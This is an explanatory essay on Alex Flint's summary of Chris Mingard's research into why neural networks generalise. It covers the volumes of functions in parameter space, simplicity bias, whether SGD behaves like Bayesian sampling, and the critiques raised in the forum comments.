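# Alex Flint's "Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks" and the simplicity bias of neural networks

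## Flint's restatement of Mingard's two claims

*Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* (2021) is a short essay by Alex Flint about why neural networks often perform well on data they weren't trained on. Flint restates several years of research by Chris Mingard and colleagues at the University of Oxford as two claims, without running any experiments himself. The first claim is that simple functions take up most of the space of possible network settings. The second is that the standard training method tends to find functions that take up a lot of that space. If both hold, trained networks will mostly compute simple functions, which Flint expects to work better on new data.

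Flint posted the essay in early May 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, and readers were arguing about it in the comments by 11 May. He was then an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *July 2021*, a Long-Term Future Fund payout report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists an $80,000 grant for his work on optimization, knowledge and agency. Mingard began studying machine learning as an Oxford undergraduate under Ard Louis, a co-author of the papers Flint discusses, and stayed on for a doctorate. His thesis was *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025).

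In his opening note, Flint describes the essay as his understanding of work that took several researchers years, after "just a few days of reading". He relies on two of Mingard's blog posts and refers readers to the papers for the methods.

### The puzzle

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Its parameters, a long list of numbers called weights and biases, determine which output it gives for each input. Each setting of the parameters gives one function, meaning a complete table of outputs over some stated set of inputs, which Flint calls a "mapping". Training changes the parameters until the outputs match a set of examples with known answers. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random parameters, measures the error on a small batch of examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error,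 and repeats. A network generalises well if its outputs are also correct for examples it did not train on.

Large networks can approximate almost any function, and Flint says that some of the functions that fit a given set of examples generalise well while others do not. His puzzle is that SGD often produces one that generalises well. Joar Skalse, one of Mingard's co-authors, wrote in *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* (2020) that most functions that fit the training data will generalise badly. This claim is stronger than Flint's, and it is the one that makes SGD's success surprising.

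Flint's toy example shows why Skalse is right. A network takes an image of two by two pixels, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. There are 2^4 = 16 possible images, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 functions. Flint stops there, but the example can be extended. If the training data give the answers for twelve of the images, there are 2^4 = 16 ways to fill in the other four, so sixteen functions fit the training data perfectly. One of them gets all four unseen images right, four get three right, six get two, four get one, and one gets none. A learner that picked one of the sixteen at random would do as well on the unseen images as one that tossed a coin for each.

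Real networks have the same freedom on a much larger scale. Mingard (2020), in *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, reports that a two-layer network can fit any labelling of 10,000 images of handwritten digits, even a nonsensical one. Trained on the true labels, the same kind of network overwhelmingly finds functions that generalise. It must therefore have an inductive bias, meaning something that makes it prefer one function over another when both fit the training data. The dispute is over where this bias comes from, and Mingard argues that most of it is already there before training starts.

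### Regions of parameter space

To explain that answer, Flint asks the reader to picture the space of all possible parameter settings. Each point in the space is one setting. Label every point with the function that the network computes there, and the space divides into regions, one for each function. Flint draws six regions on a flat page, though a real parameter space has as many dimensions as the network has parameters, and he expects all 65,536 functions of the toy case to turn up somewhere. (They will if the network has enough neurons between input and output. Some functions are out of reach without such a hidden layer.)

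The volume of a function f, written P(f), is the size of its region. Parameters can in principle grow without limit, so Mingard defines volume as the probability that a network computes f when its parameters are drawn at random from the distribution used to initialize them. Flint then asks whether the regions are all the same size and, if not, which functions have the larger ones.

A commenter, drocta, worked out part of the answer for a smaller case than Flint's. The network has two binary inputs, a and b, and no hidden layer. It outputs 1 when xa + yb + z is greater than zero, where x, y and z are its only parameters. It can compute fourteen of the sixteen functions of two binary inputs. drocta found that when x, y and z are drawn uniformly from a cube centred on zero, the function that always outputs 1 takes up 13/48 of the cube's volume. The function OR (1 if either input is 1) takes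 up 2/48, and AND (1 only if both are) takes up 1/48.

The figure of 1/48 for AND can be checked by hand. AND requires x + z and y + z to be negative while x + y + z is positive. If c stands for −z, then x and y must each be less than c but add up to more than c. In a cube with sides running from −1 to 1, this leaves a triangle of area c²/2 for each c between 0 and 1. Adding up these triangles gives 1/6, and dividing by the cube's volume of 8 gives 1/48. A function that ignores its inputs has thirteen times the volume of AND. The example does little more than illustrate what volume means, since it covers only three functions in a network with three parameters, and drocta draws evenly from a cube while Mingard typically uses a bell-curve distribution.

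### The simplicity claim

Flint claims that the regions with large volume belong to simple functions. He calls a function simple if it has low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the function's outputs. A rule such as "output 0 if the number of black pixels is even" takes a line of code, whereas an arbitrary assignment of 0s and 1s needs a program that lists every output.

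Flint words the claim in two ways that are not equivalent. He writes in his summary that simple functions fill most of parameter space, and in a later heading that simple functions have larger volumes than complex ones. If a handful of simple functions filled nearly all the space and many other simple functions had almost none of it, the summary would be true but the heading would be misleading. The summary's wording is enough to explain why networks usually end up with a simple function.

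A flexible family of functions need not have this property. Flint's counterexample is polynomials, whose parameter space, he says, is "certainly not dominated by simple mappings". He does not argue the point, but a straight line is a polynomial of degree 50 in which 49 of the 51 coefficients are exactly zero, and coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution will essentially never come out that way. In his blog post, Mingard shows the consequences by fitting three models to five points from a slightly perturbed sine curve. A polynomial of degree 5 stayed fairly close to the curve, since having six parameters for five points left it little freedom to deviate. One of degree 50 also passed through the points but generalised badly. A neural network with more than 10,000 parameters produced a simple curve, less good than a sine but better than the degree-50 polynomial. When Mingard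 added extra points chosen to force a more complicated curve, the network fitted those as well, so lack of capacity does not explain why its first curve was simple.

For evidence at a more realistic scale, Flint turns to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. He treats each pixel as black or white and mistakenly gives the number of possible images as 2^56. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the number is 2^784, or about 10^236. With ten possible labels for each image, there are 10^(2^784) functions. MNIST pixels are actually shades of grey, and Mingard made the labels binary, not the pixels, using 0 for even digits and 1 for odd. These errors don't affect Flint's argument, which depends only on there being too many functions to list one by one.

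### The sampling claim

Mingard's explanation also requires SGD to land on functions roughly in proportion to their volume, because large regions would not matter if their size had no effect on where SGD ended up. Flint points out that optimisation algorithms are designed to optimise, not to sample a space evenly.

Mingard presents this as a claim about Bayesian inference, the rule for updating a prior probability in the light of evidence. Let the volume P(f) be the prior, and let S be the training set. Bayes' rule then gives

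P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) × P(f) / P(S)

Here P(S|f) is 1 if f fits every training example and 0 if it does not, and P(S) is the total volume of all the functions that fit. Flint calls this description reasonable but "not the most direct way to understand what's going on". He prefers a picture. Take the map of parameter space and delete every region whose function gets even one training example wrong. Then ask whether SGD is more likely to end up in the larger of the regions that are left. (In ordinary practice people do not insist on a perfect training score; Flint notes that doing so simplifies the experiments.)

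Both descriptions lead to the same probabilities, as drocta's network shows. Suppose the training data cover every pair of inputs except the one where both are 0, and the output is 1 in each case. Of the fourteen functions this network can compute, only OR, with volume 2/48, and the function that always outputs 1, with volume 13/48, fit the data. Drawing parameters at random until a setting fits the data gives the constant function with probability 13/15 and OR with probability 2/15. Bayes' rule gives the same result because each likelihood is 0 or 1, so it only removes the functions that don't fit and rescales the volumes of the rest.

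Flint's picture is useful because it separates two ideas that the word "Bayesian" can cover. Mingard's blog post treats P_B(f|S) as an estimate of how likely f is to be the true function, which makes sense only if the prior suits the world. The other idea is that SGD behaves like random drawing, and an experiment can settle that without assumptions about which function is likely to be true. The experiment compares guessing parameters until some setting fits all the training data with running SGD until it does. Guessing favours functions that occupy large regions of parameter space, since a function with twice the volume is twice as likely to come up. If SGD produces the same functions with about the same frequencies, it favours large regions too. Guessing would take impossibly long on real data, so in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues approximated it.

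### Where Occam's razor comes in

Together, the two claims imply only that a trained network will probably compute a simple function. To conclude that it will also probably be right about new data, one must assume that simple functions generalise better. Flint takes this assumption, in half a sentence, from Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts. Mingard more clearly presents it as an assumption in his blog post, where he writes that "if we assume that functions in the real world are simple", the bias towards simplicity would explain why networks generalise.

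This is an assumption about the world, and no fact about networks can establish it. In the example with OR, if the true rule is OR, a learner that draws at random from the functions that fit will be wrong about the missing case 13 times in 15, because its preference for the simplest function misleads it. If coin flips decided the labels, no preference among functions would help. The assumption can be tested on particular datasets, and Mingard reports that simpler functions did generalise better on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It is reasonable to expect something similar of many other practical tasks, since people choose tasks in which they believe there is a pattern to find. But the explanation covers only data that are simple in the same sense as the functions the network favours, so the choice of complexity measure matters more than Flint's essay suggests.

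### What changed after publication

Flint revised the essay twice in response to comments. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, called the phrase "low Kolmogorov complexity" "extremely misleading". He thought it accurate to say that simple functions have larger volumes, but said that the measure of simplicity involved captures only some ways of compressing a function, while Kolmogorov complexity allows for every computable way. Mingard agreed in the comments that Kolmogorov complexity was not the best measure here and said that his own blog post should have been clearer. Flint added a sentence saying that the paper uses a proxy "pretty different from Kolmogorov complexity", but he kept the original phrase in his outline and in the rest of the argument.

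The other revision is a short section on scale, which Flint credits to a commenter called interstice. The experiments retrain networks from scratch hundreds of thousands of times, which is practical only for small networks on small tasks, and Flint says it remains open whether the results hold for larger ones. Interstice also argued that the papers show that functions with large volumes are simple, which is different from showing that simple functions have large volumes, and doubted that random sampling could reproduce the way networks trained by SGD develop useful internal features. Flint discussed some of this in the comments but did not add it to the essay.

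Flint writes that Mingard's results "suggest but do not decisively prove" the two claims. He calls the results on the volumes of simple functions "highly suggestive" but not definitive.

Flint closes with a brief paragraph on AI safety, in which he argues that aligning present-day machine learning systems requires understanding how and why they work. Much research in the field consists of finding small tricks that improve performance on particular datasets, and he thinks this seldom adds to that understanding. He says Mingard's work does, and that it is a good example of how to combine theory and experiment. Flint draws no conclusion about inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective it was trained on and not another that fits the same training data. Skalse came closer to the subject in his 2020 post, which listed "the risk of mesa-optimisation" among the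 things that understanding inductive bias would help to explain. This is the risk that training might produce a system that is itself an optimiser with its own objective.

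## Do simple functions occupy more of parameter space?

Flint's first claim is about volumes, which Mingard defines with an integral. Let θ stand for a complete setting of a network's parameters, N(θ) for the function the network then computes, and p(θ) for the probability density of the initialisation distribution. The volume of a function f is

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

The bracket is 1 when the network computes f and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the total probability of the parameter settings that give f. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers estimate it by sampling parameters many times and counting how often each function comes up. They therefore see only functions with fairly large volumes.

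### The coding argument

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave a theoretical reason to expect complex functions to have small volumes. They applied an upper bound that descends from a theorem by the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

P(f) ≲ 2^−(aK(f) + b)

K(f) estimates the complexity of f in bits, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. Since a is positive, the upper bound on a function's volume falls exponentially as its complexity rises.

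The proof shows that functions filling much of parameter space have short descriptions. Suppose a network has finitely many parameter settings, and a short program describes how it turns a setting into a function. We can run through every setting and tabulate P(f), the fraction of settings that produce each function f. We can then give common functions short binary codewords and rare ones long codewords, much as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. Standard methods achieve codewords of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. A program containing the description of the network and the codeword for f can rebuild the table and look f up, so the Kolmogorov complexity of f is at most about log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant. For a function that fills a thousandth of parameter space, that is about ten bits plus the constant. Rearranging this inequality gives the bound, with a and b added because a practical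 estimate replaces true Kolmogorov complexity.

The proof relies on counting parameter settings, but real-valued parameters have uncountably many. Skalse, who sketched the proof in the comments under his 2020 post, therefore treated it as an aid to intuition, not as a theorem about neural networks. Another commenter pointed out that computers store parameters as floating-point numbers, which are finite in number. Valle Pérez and colleagues also say that the parameters can be made discrete without losing anything. The gap looks repairable because the proof assigns codewords to functions, and there are finitely many functions.

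*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) lists limitations that matter more. The rigorous result covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when it is large. It implies that if functions occupy unequal volumes of a network's parameter space, the large volumes belong to simple functions, but it doesn't explain why the volumes are unequal. It also takes little account of the network's architecture, which may matter a good deal in practice.

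### A ceiling without a floor

The bound implies that a function with a large volume is simple, but not that a simple function has a large volume, because it only sets an upper limit on each function's volume. Flint reverses the implication in his outline and in the heading of his section on volumes. Mingard agreed with interstice on this point and said that he and his co-authors do not claim that simple functions have large volumes.

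Levin's original theorem does give a lower bound on the probability of simple outputs. It concerns a universal computer running random programs. If a short program produces an output, random bits will sometimes match that program, so the output can't be too improbable. A neural network's parameters are not a general programming language, so a function with a short program isn't guaranteed to correspond to many parameter settings, or to any.

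*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) studies the outputs that fall far below the ceiling. In one example, two folded shapes of a short RNA strand have the same estimated complexity, 21.4 bits, but random sequences fold into one about 560 times as often as the other, because the rarer shape contains isolated bonds that are physically hard to form. The paper also shows that outputs at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ), up to a constant factor. Mingard told interstice that simple functions with small volumes "should exist, but should be rare". They are rare in the sense that they fill a small share of parameter space, but there may still be a great many of them.

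### The smallest example in full

drocta's network, which outputs 1 when xa + yb + z is positive, is small enough to work through completely. Its parameters x, y and z each run from −1 to 1 and fill a cube of volume 8, and the method that gave AND its 1/48 works for the other functions too.

The function that always outputs 1 requires z, x + z, y + z and x + y + z all to be positive. For a given z between 0 and 1, the second and third conditions confine x and y to a square with sides of 1 + z. The fourth cuts a triangle of area z²/2 off one corner. Integrating (1 + z)² − z²/2 from z = 0 to 1 gives 7/3 − 1/6 = 13/6, and dividing by 8, the volume of the whole cube, gives 13/48.

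The function that copies a and ignores b requires x + z and x + y + z to be positive and z and y + z to be negative. If c = −z, then x must be greater than c and y must lie between c − x and c, an interval of length x. For each c, the allowed values of x and y cover an area of (1 − c²)/2. Integrating this area over c from 0 to 1 gives a volume of 1/3, which is 1/24 of the cube, or 2/48.

Reversing the signs of x, y and z swaps the 0s and 1s in the output, so each function has the same volume as its opposite.

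| Functions | Volume of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0, always 1 | 13/48 | 26/48 |
| a, b, not a, not b, OR, NOR, "a and not b", "b and not a", "a implies b", "b implies a" | 2/48 | 20/48 |
| AND, NAND | 1/48 | 2/48 |
| XOR, XNOR | 0 | 0 |

The totals add up to 48/48. XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, has no share because no parameters can produce it. It requires x + z and y + z to be positive, so their sum, x + y + 2z, must be positive. It also requires z and x + y + z to be zero or negative, but they have the same sum, so that sum can't be positive.

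The two constant functions are the simplest and have by far the largest volumes. This surprised drocta, since each constant function has to satisfy four inequalities, while AND has to satisfy only three. Among the other functions, volume has little to do with simplicity. Copying the input a takes no logical operation but has the same volume as OR. AND has half the volume of OR, although swapping 0s and 1s in the inputs and outputs turns one into the other. XOR has no volume, even though it can be stated in a few words.

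### Parity and the identity function

XOR is impossible here only because the network has no hidden layer. Mingard and colleagues prove that a single hidden layer of 2^(n−1) neurons can express every Boolean function with n binary inputs and one binary output. Two hidden neurons are enough for XOR.

Flint's example of a simple function checks whether the number of black pixels is even, which amounts to taking the XOR of all four pixels. Functions of this kind are called parity functions. Eight hidden neurons are enough to express this one, but no one appears to have published a measurement of parity's volume in a network with hidden layers. The published results are about training. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes parity as a standard hard case for gradient-based learning, and cites a proof that a broad class of algorithms that learn from statistics of the data need exponentially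 many queries to learn it in the worst case. The proof shows that parity is hard to find, but doesn't settle whether its volume is also small.

Parity may not be a counterexample, depending on how one measures simplicity. A short program computes it, but it is very complex by some of the other measures that Valle Pérez and colleagues used. One is the length of the shortest formula of a certain type, a list of input patterns joined by "or". For seven inputs, parity needs 64 patterns, the most that any function can need. Another is the share of inputs for which changing a single bit can change the output, which is 100% for parity. If volume follows these measures, parity should have a tiny volume, and Flint's choice of example was unlucky.

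Skalse's counterexample is the identity function, which takes a number written in binary and returns the same number. He says that ordinary fully connected networks have great difficulty learning it. A network trained only on odd numbers will not reliably get even numbers right. He argues that the rule "each output equals the matching input" has no compact representation in the weights, so the function occupies a small volume of parameter space despite its short program. He infers this from how networks behave and gives no measurement.

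A formula in the 2019 paper supports him in the simplest case. For a network with n inputs, no hidden layer, no bias, and weights spread evenly around zero, Mingard and colleagues calculate that the function copying a particular input has volume 2^(−n)/n!. With seven inputs that is 1 in 645,120, while the function that always outputs 0 has a volume of 1 in 128. If such a network had seven outputs, each with its own weights, the identity function would require all seven to copy the right input, so its volume would be about 2 × 10^−41. Simplicity still has some effect, though. With five inputs, the function copying one of them is about three times as likely as the average function that outputs 1 for half of all input combinations.

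### Measurements on seven inputs

Most of the direct evidence comes from networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Such a network has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. In 2018 Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random parameters for a network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons, up to ten billion times. Some functions came up repeatedly, and all of the common ones were simple. If all functions had equal volumes in parameter space, the chance of seeing any function twice even in a hundred million draws would be around 10^−23.

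The main measure was Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from a method of file compression. One writes the function's 128 outputs as a string in a fixed order, reads along it, and starts a new "word" each time the current stretch has not appeared before. A string with a repeating pattern yields few words and counts as simple. The other measures gave similar results, as did a test on a larger image-processing network with a random sample of 1,000 photographs as inputs.

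The 2019 paper proved part of this for the network with no hidden layer and no bias. If t is the number of inputs for which the network outputs 1, then every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 is equally likely. This is because, if the sizes of the weights are fixed and only their signs vary, there are 2^n combinations of signs, and each gives a different t. With two inputs, two positive weights give t = 3, two negative weights give t = 0, and the mixed cases give 1 and 2. Only one function has t = 0, while a great many have t near the middle, so a function that outputs nearly all 0s or nearly all 1s gets far more volume than one with an even mix. Mingard, commenting under Flint's essay, called this a "(fairly trivial) bias towards simple functions". This bias does not explain why an alternating output such as 010101…, which is half 1s, should be more common than an irregular one with equally many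 1s.

In these early experiments, the bias towards simplicity hardly changed whatever the researchers did to the initialisation, so they couldn't rule out that some other property of networks explained generalisation. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias by using a ten-layer network with a different activation function, tanh, and increasing the spread of the random initial weights from 1 to 8. Large weights put a tanh network into a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Across one hundred million samples at each setting, the bias towards simple functions weakened as the spread increased.

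They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the chaotic networks made many more mistakes than the ordinary ones. When it was very complex, both did badly. A learner that picked uniformly at random from the 2^64 functions fitting the training data did no better than chance. The pattern was similar for standard image datasets: networks with a larger spread of initial weights or more layers did worse on new images. This is the best evidence that the bias matters, but changing the initial weights also changes where training starts and how it proceeds, so the bias may not account for the whole difference.

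The chaotic networks were still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at a spread of 8 the simplest functions had about 10^25 times the average volume. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the complex functions together still took up most of the volume. In the ordinary network, the volume of each function shrinks with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grows. The two effects nearly cancel, so a random draw is about as likely to give a function of high complexity as one of low complexity.

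Flint's claim that simple functions fill most of parameter space is therefore too strong for this network. But an even spread across levels of complexity is enough for learning a simple target, because the training data rule out almost all functions unrelated to it. Such a function has a one in two chance of matching each training label, so 64 examples remove all but about one part in 2^64 of the volume these functions occupy. The target keeps its whole volume, which is roughly 2^(−K). If K is well below 64, the target and functions very close to it will make up most of the remaining volume.

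### Which kind of simplicity?

Compression programs illustrate Wentworth's point that the measures in these experiments miss some kinds of pattern. Any file that a ZIP program can shrink has low Kolmogorov complexity, but some files with low Kolmogorov complexity don't shrink. For example, a ZIP program finds no pattern in the digits of π, although a short program can print them. In the discussion under Skalse's post, Wentworth suggested that the relevant property was closer to smoothness, which would mainly help a network interpolate between its training examples. Skalse answered that the identity function is very smooth and networks still struggle with it, which Wentworth called a clever example.

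Neither description fits, and the experiments do not identify a better one. Valle Pérez and colleagues say there is nothing fundamental about Lempel–Ziv complexity and leave open which measure best captures the regularities in real data. They also found that networks could generalise on some targets with the highest possible Lempel–Ziv score, provided the targets weren't truly random. The bias therefore seems to reflect some patterns that Lempel–Ziv compression misses, though far fewer than Kolmogorov complexity captures.

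The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different worry, that turning inputs into a finite list of symbols discards the distances between them. Most real inputs are continuous, and those distances often matter. He compared a bell curve with the same curve cut into pieces and scattered along the number line. The two are equally simple by the usual measure of information, but the scattered version is far harder to describe for anyone who cares about getting an answer approximately right. Skalse replied that he and his colleagues use discrete measures as a proxy, that most measures of complexity roughly agree, and that one can't estimate volumes by sampling without sorting functions into a finite number of groups. nostalgebraist countered that measures may agree about one object and still disagree after someone translates it into another.

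His criticism applies most strongly to Lempel–Ziv complexity. It applies less strongly to the critical sample ratio, which the researchers used for images. This is the share of inputs that have a differently labelled point close by, so it depends on distance, and random networks favoured simpler functions by this measure too. However, all of this work concerns classification, and Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that theories of networks with continuous outputs are hard to connect with theirs.

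Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted the theoretical argument. He pointed out that one can always give short codewords to probable things, so the argument would apply to any machine learning method and can't explain what is special about neural networks. Skalse disagreed that it covers every method, since it requires far more parameter settings than functions, a map between them that is simple to describe, and volumes that are already unequal. But he granted that it does not identify the mechanism or distinguish between network architectures, whose biases clearly differ. Shah still did not find it compelling, though he thought the conclusion was probably mostly correct based on the empirical evidence. The 2025 experiments support his doubts about the theory, because simpler functions also had larger volumes in the chaotic networks, as one would expect from the coding argument, yet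 those networks generalised badly.

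## Does gradient descent behave like random sampling?

Testing Flint's second claim means comparing P_B(f|S), the probability that random guessing ends at the function f, with P_SGD(f|S), the probability that SGD ends at f when it starts from random parameters and runs until it fits the training set S. With N(θ) and p(θ) as before,

P_SGD(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[N(θ₁) = f] q(θ₁|θ₀, S) p(θ₀) dθ₀ dθ₁

Here θ₀ is the starting point, θ₁ is the point where training stops, and q is the probability that SGD gets from θ₀ to θ₁. If P_SGD and P_B are about equal, the bias that makes networks generalise must already lie in the volumes.

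### The 2021 experiment

To compare gradient descent with random sampling, Mingard and colleagues had to decide when two networks compute the same function. If the networks had to agree on every possible image, no function would ever turn up twice. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* they therefore counted two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same even-or-odd labels to 100 test images. That still leaves 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, functions that fit the training data. The correct labels for the test images are used only to count each function's mistakes afterwards.

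To estimate P_SGD, Mingard and his colleagues drew random parameters for a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and trained it on 10,000 MNIST images. They stopped after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, then recorded the labels the network gave to 100 test images. They repeated this between 10,000 and a million times, depending on the experiment, and counted how often each sequence of labels occurred.

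Since guessing would take far too long, they estimated P_B with a Gaussian process instead. A random network's output for an image is a sum of contributions from the neurons in its last hidden layer. As the number of neurons grows, the distribution of this sum approaches a bell curve, and the joint distribution of the outputs for several images approaches a multidimensional bell curve. The architecture determines how strongly the outputs for any two images are correlated, and similar images usually get similar outputs. The Gaussian process describes random networks exactly only when their layers are infinitely wide.

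A joint bell curve is useful because, once some of its values are known, simple formulas give the distribution of the rest. Suppose the outputs for two images each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If training fixes the first output at +1, the second has mean 0.9 and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so it is positive with a probability of about 98%. With a correlation of 0.1 the probability is only 54%, and with no correlation it is 50%, so the first output provides no information about the second. The same calculation, done with matrices, handles 10,000 training images. Mingard and colleagues could then draw labels for the test images a million times without finding any network that fits the training data.

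This stand-in differs from random sampling in two ways. The network is infinitely wide, and the calculation favours outputs close to the training targets of +1 and −1, whereas a network fits the labels if its outputs have the right sign. The researchers also ran a version that requires only the right sign, but it needs a further approximation and matched trained networks less closely.

In the main experiment, SGD and the Gaussian process had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.70% of SGD's results and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results under each method. A function's probability under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its probability under the Gaussian process, although the average probability of a function that fits the data is only about 10^−30. On average, SGD mislabelled 1.88% of the test images and the Gaussian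 process 1.61%, whereas a learner that chose evenly among all the functions that fit the data would mislabel half the images.

The 913 functions amount to many fewer than 913 separate confirmations. Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different test images were roughly independent, so one can estimate a function's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its 100 labels. If two methods are more likely to misclassify the same few images, they will therefore agree about the probabilities of hundreds of functions. The agreement is still informative, because SGD could have been more likely to misclassify different images.

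Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement by picturing a landscape in which each function has a basin. A function's volume is the size of its basin, and P_SGD depends on how many starting points lead into that basin. The two could differ, but if some basins are many orders of magnitude larger than others, more starting points will probably lead into the larger ones. The researchers present this as a heuristic argument. It does not apply to every learner, and it should fail unless the volumes are very unequal.

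### What "almost" concedes

The "almost" in the full title, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, refers to differences from random sampling that depend on how the optimiser is set up. With a variant of SGD called Adam and a different measure of error, the average test error was 1.13% when each step used 32 images, 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. Making the steps four times as large reduced the error with 512 images to 2.14%. These settings don't change the volumes of functions, so the differences come from training. Mingard and colleagues argue that such effects matter for fine-tuning a network that already generalises but not for explaining why it generalises at all. That is fair here, since changing the settings moves the error by about one and a half percentage points, while the bias common to all of them brings it down from 50%.

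SGD and the Gaussian process matched much less closely when the data was noisy. When the researchers randomised a fifth of the MNIST training labels, SGD's average error rose to 13.4%, compared with 5.80% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's results but only 24.3% of SGD's. This fits the landscape argument, because noisy labels make the volumes of the remaining functions less unequal. It also means that SGD does not always sample by volume. The agreement became considerably tighter as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

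SGD also differs from random sampling in that it stops as soon as it reaches the edge of the region that fits the data, whereas random sampling can land anywhere inside. This should make little difference to the results, because in spaces with many dimensions most of a region's volume lies close to its edge. When Mingard and colleagues continued training for 64 more passes with another optimiser, Adagrad, the correlation remained about as strong.

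Wentworth at first doubted that the plots supported the conclusion. In the discussion under Skalse's post, he pointed out that many of them were far from equality and that the paper gave no statistical measure of fit. He argued that the plots showed that the architecture contributes a bias, but not that SGD contributes none. Showing the latter would require accounting for the architecture's contribution and finding that little bias remained.

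After Mingard wrote to him, Wentworth read the full paper and made a rough estimate. Functions with a Bayesian probability above about 10^−10 had errors of around 5%, and SGD usually found functions above that level. If SGD added no bias of its own, its error should also be around 5%, and it was. This persuaded him that the "vast majority" of the bias comes from the volumes, though he said the estimate could not rule out a small contribution from SGD. The estimate is too coarse to detect even the effect of changing the batch size, but it answers his original objection, because a large bias from SGD would have changed the error.

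### The dispute over features

Interstice's main objection, in a comment on Flint's essay, was that networks trained by SGD seem to develop useful internal features, such as a neuron that responds to cars, and the Gaussian process leaves this out. In an infinitely wide network sampled at random, the hidden layers remain as random as they were before training, and only the last layer reflects the data. Such a network can still recognise cars by adding up a huge number of random features. Interstice suspected that it would generalise less well than a network with a real car detector, but admitted that this was partly conjecture. Interstice also cited work by Greg Yang showing that, with suitable scaling, even infinitely wide networks can learn features when trained by SGD.

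Mingard replied that he was using the Gaussian process only to measure the volumes of functions near the starting point, so its inability to learn features did not matter. He also argued that features do not improve the inductive bias at all. Suppose we fix all the layers except the last at random values, discard any draw that makes it impossible to fit the data, and then sample the last layer until the network fits. Mingard said that this gives the same distribution of functions as sampling the whole network. If SGD also samples by volume, learning features can't make it generalise better. In his view, networks need features for expressivity, the ability to represent the required function. A very wide random layer contains enough features to fit almost anything, but a narrow one has to learn the right ones. He gave the example of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where each input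 has about 200,000 numbers and the layers of a typical network are at least a hundred times narrower.

The argument works for infinitely wide networks but has a gap for finite ones. Suppose half of all random draws of the early layers contain a good feature. With those draws, a random last layer fits the data once in 100 tries, and with the rest it fits once in 10,000. If we resample the whole network on every try, 100 of every 101 successes will have the good feature, compared with only half if we fix the early layers and resample only the last layer until it fits. Random sampling can therefore select features in a narrow network, and those features can affect which function the network ends up with. This supports Mingard's view that feature learning need not be unique to SGD, but undermines his claim that it makes no difference to generalisation.

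Interstice accepted the argument as a further reason to think that randomly sampled networks don't learn features, but denied that it applied to SGD. You can get a narrow network to fit the data by widening it, resampling all its parameters or training it, and interstice saw no reason why all three should have the same bias. Mingard agreed that width has some effect. He also suggested that random sampling might change the hidden layers of an infinitely wide network even if the change couldn't be seen in its outputs. Interstice later found a paper that derived the distribution of the weights in each layer and showed that only the last layer's distribution had changed.

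That settled the question for infinite width, but not for the finite networks that people use. Mingard called his position on features a conjecture, and said he would accept it only once someone could rigorously compare a finite network trained by random sampling with the same network trained by SGD. Interstice conceded that the 2021 experiment compared whole distributions and not just accuracy, and that the choice of architecture matters more than the choice between similar optimisers, but still expected that using such an optimiser instead of random sampling would make a large difference on harder problems.

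### Guess and check without the Gaussian process

Later researchers have tested random sampling, often called "guess and check", more directly. They want to know whether the volume hypothesis is true, which says that networks generalise mainly because functions that generalise well occupy more of the parameter space that fits the data. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) describe conflicting early results. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent and improved as networks got wider. In 2024 Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that work. They found that guess and check generalised worse than gradient descent and that only gradient descent benefited from extra width.

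Alexander and colleagues looked for a provable answer in a simplified model called matrix factorisation. The task is to recover an unknown matrix W* from a limited number of measurements, each of which is a weighted sum of its entries. The "network" is a product of several weight matrices, sometimes with a nonlinear function applied between them. Its depth is the number of matrices, and its width is the size of the inner ones. The researchers tested generalisation by checking the product against measurements that the training data leave completely undetermined.

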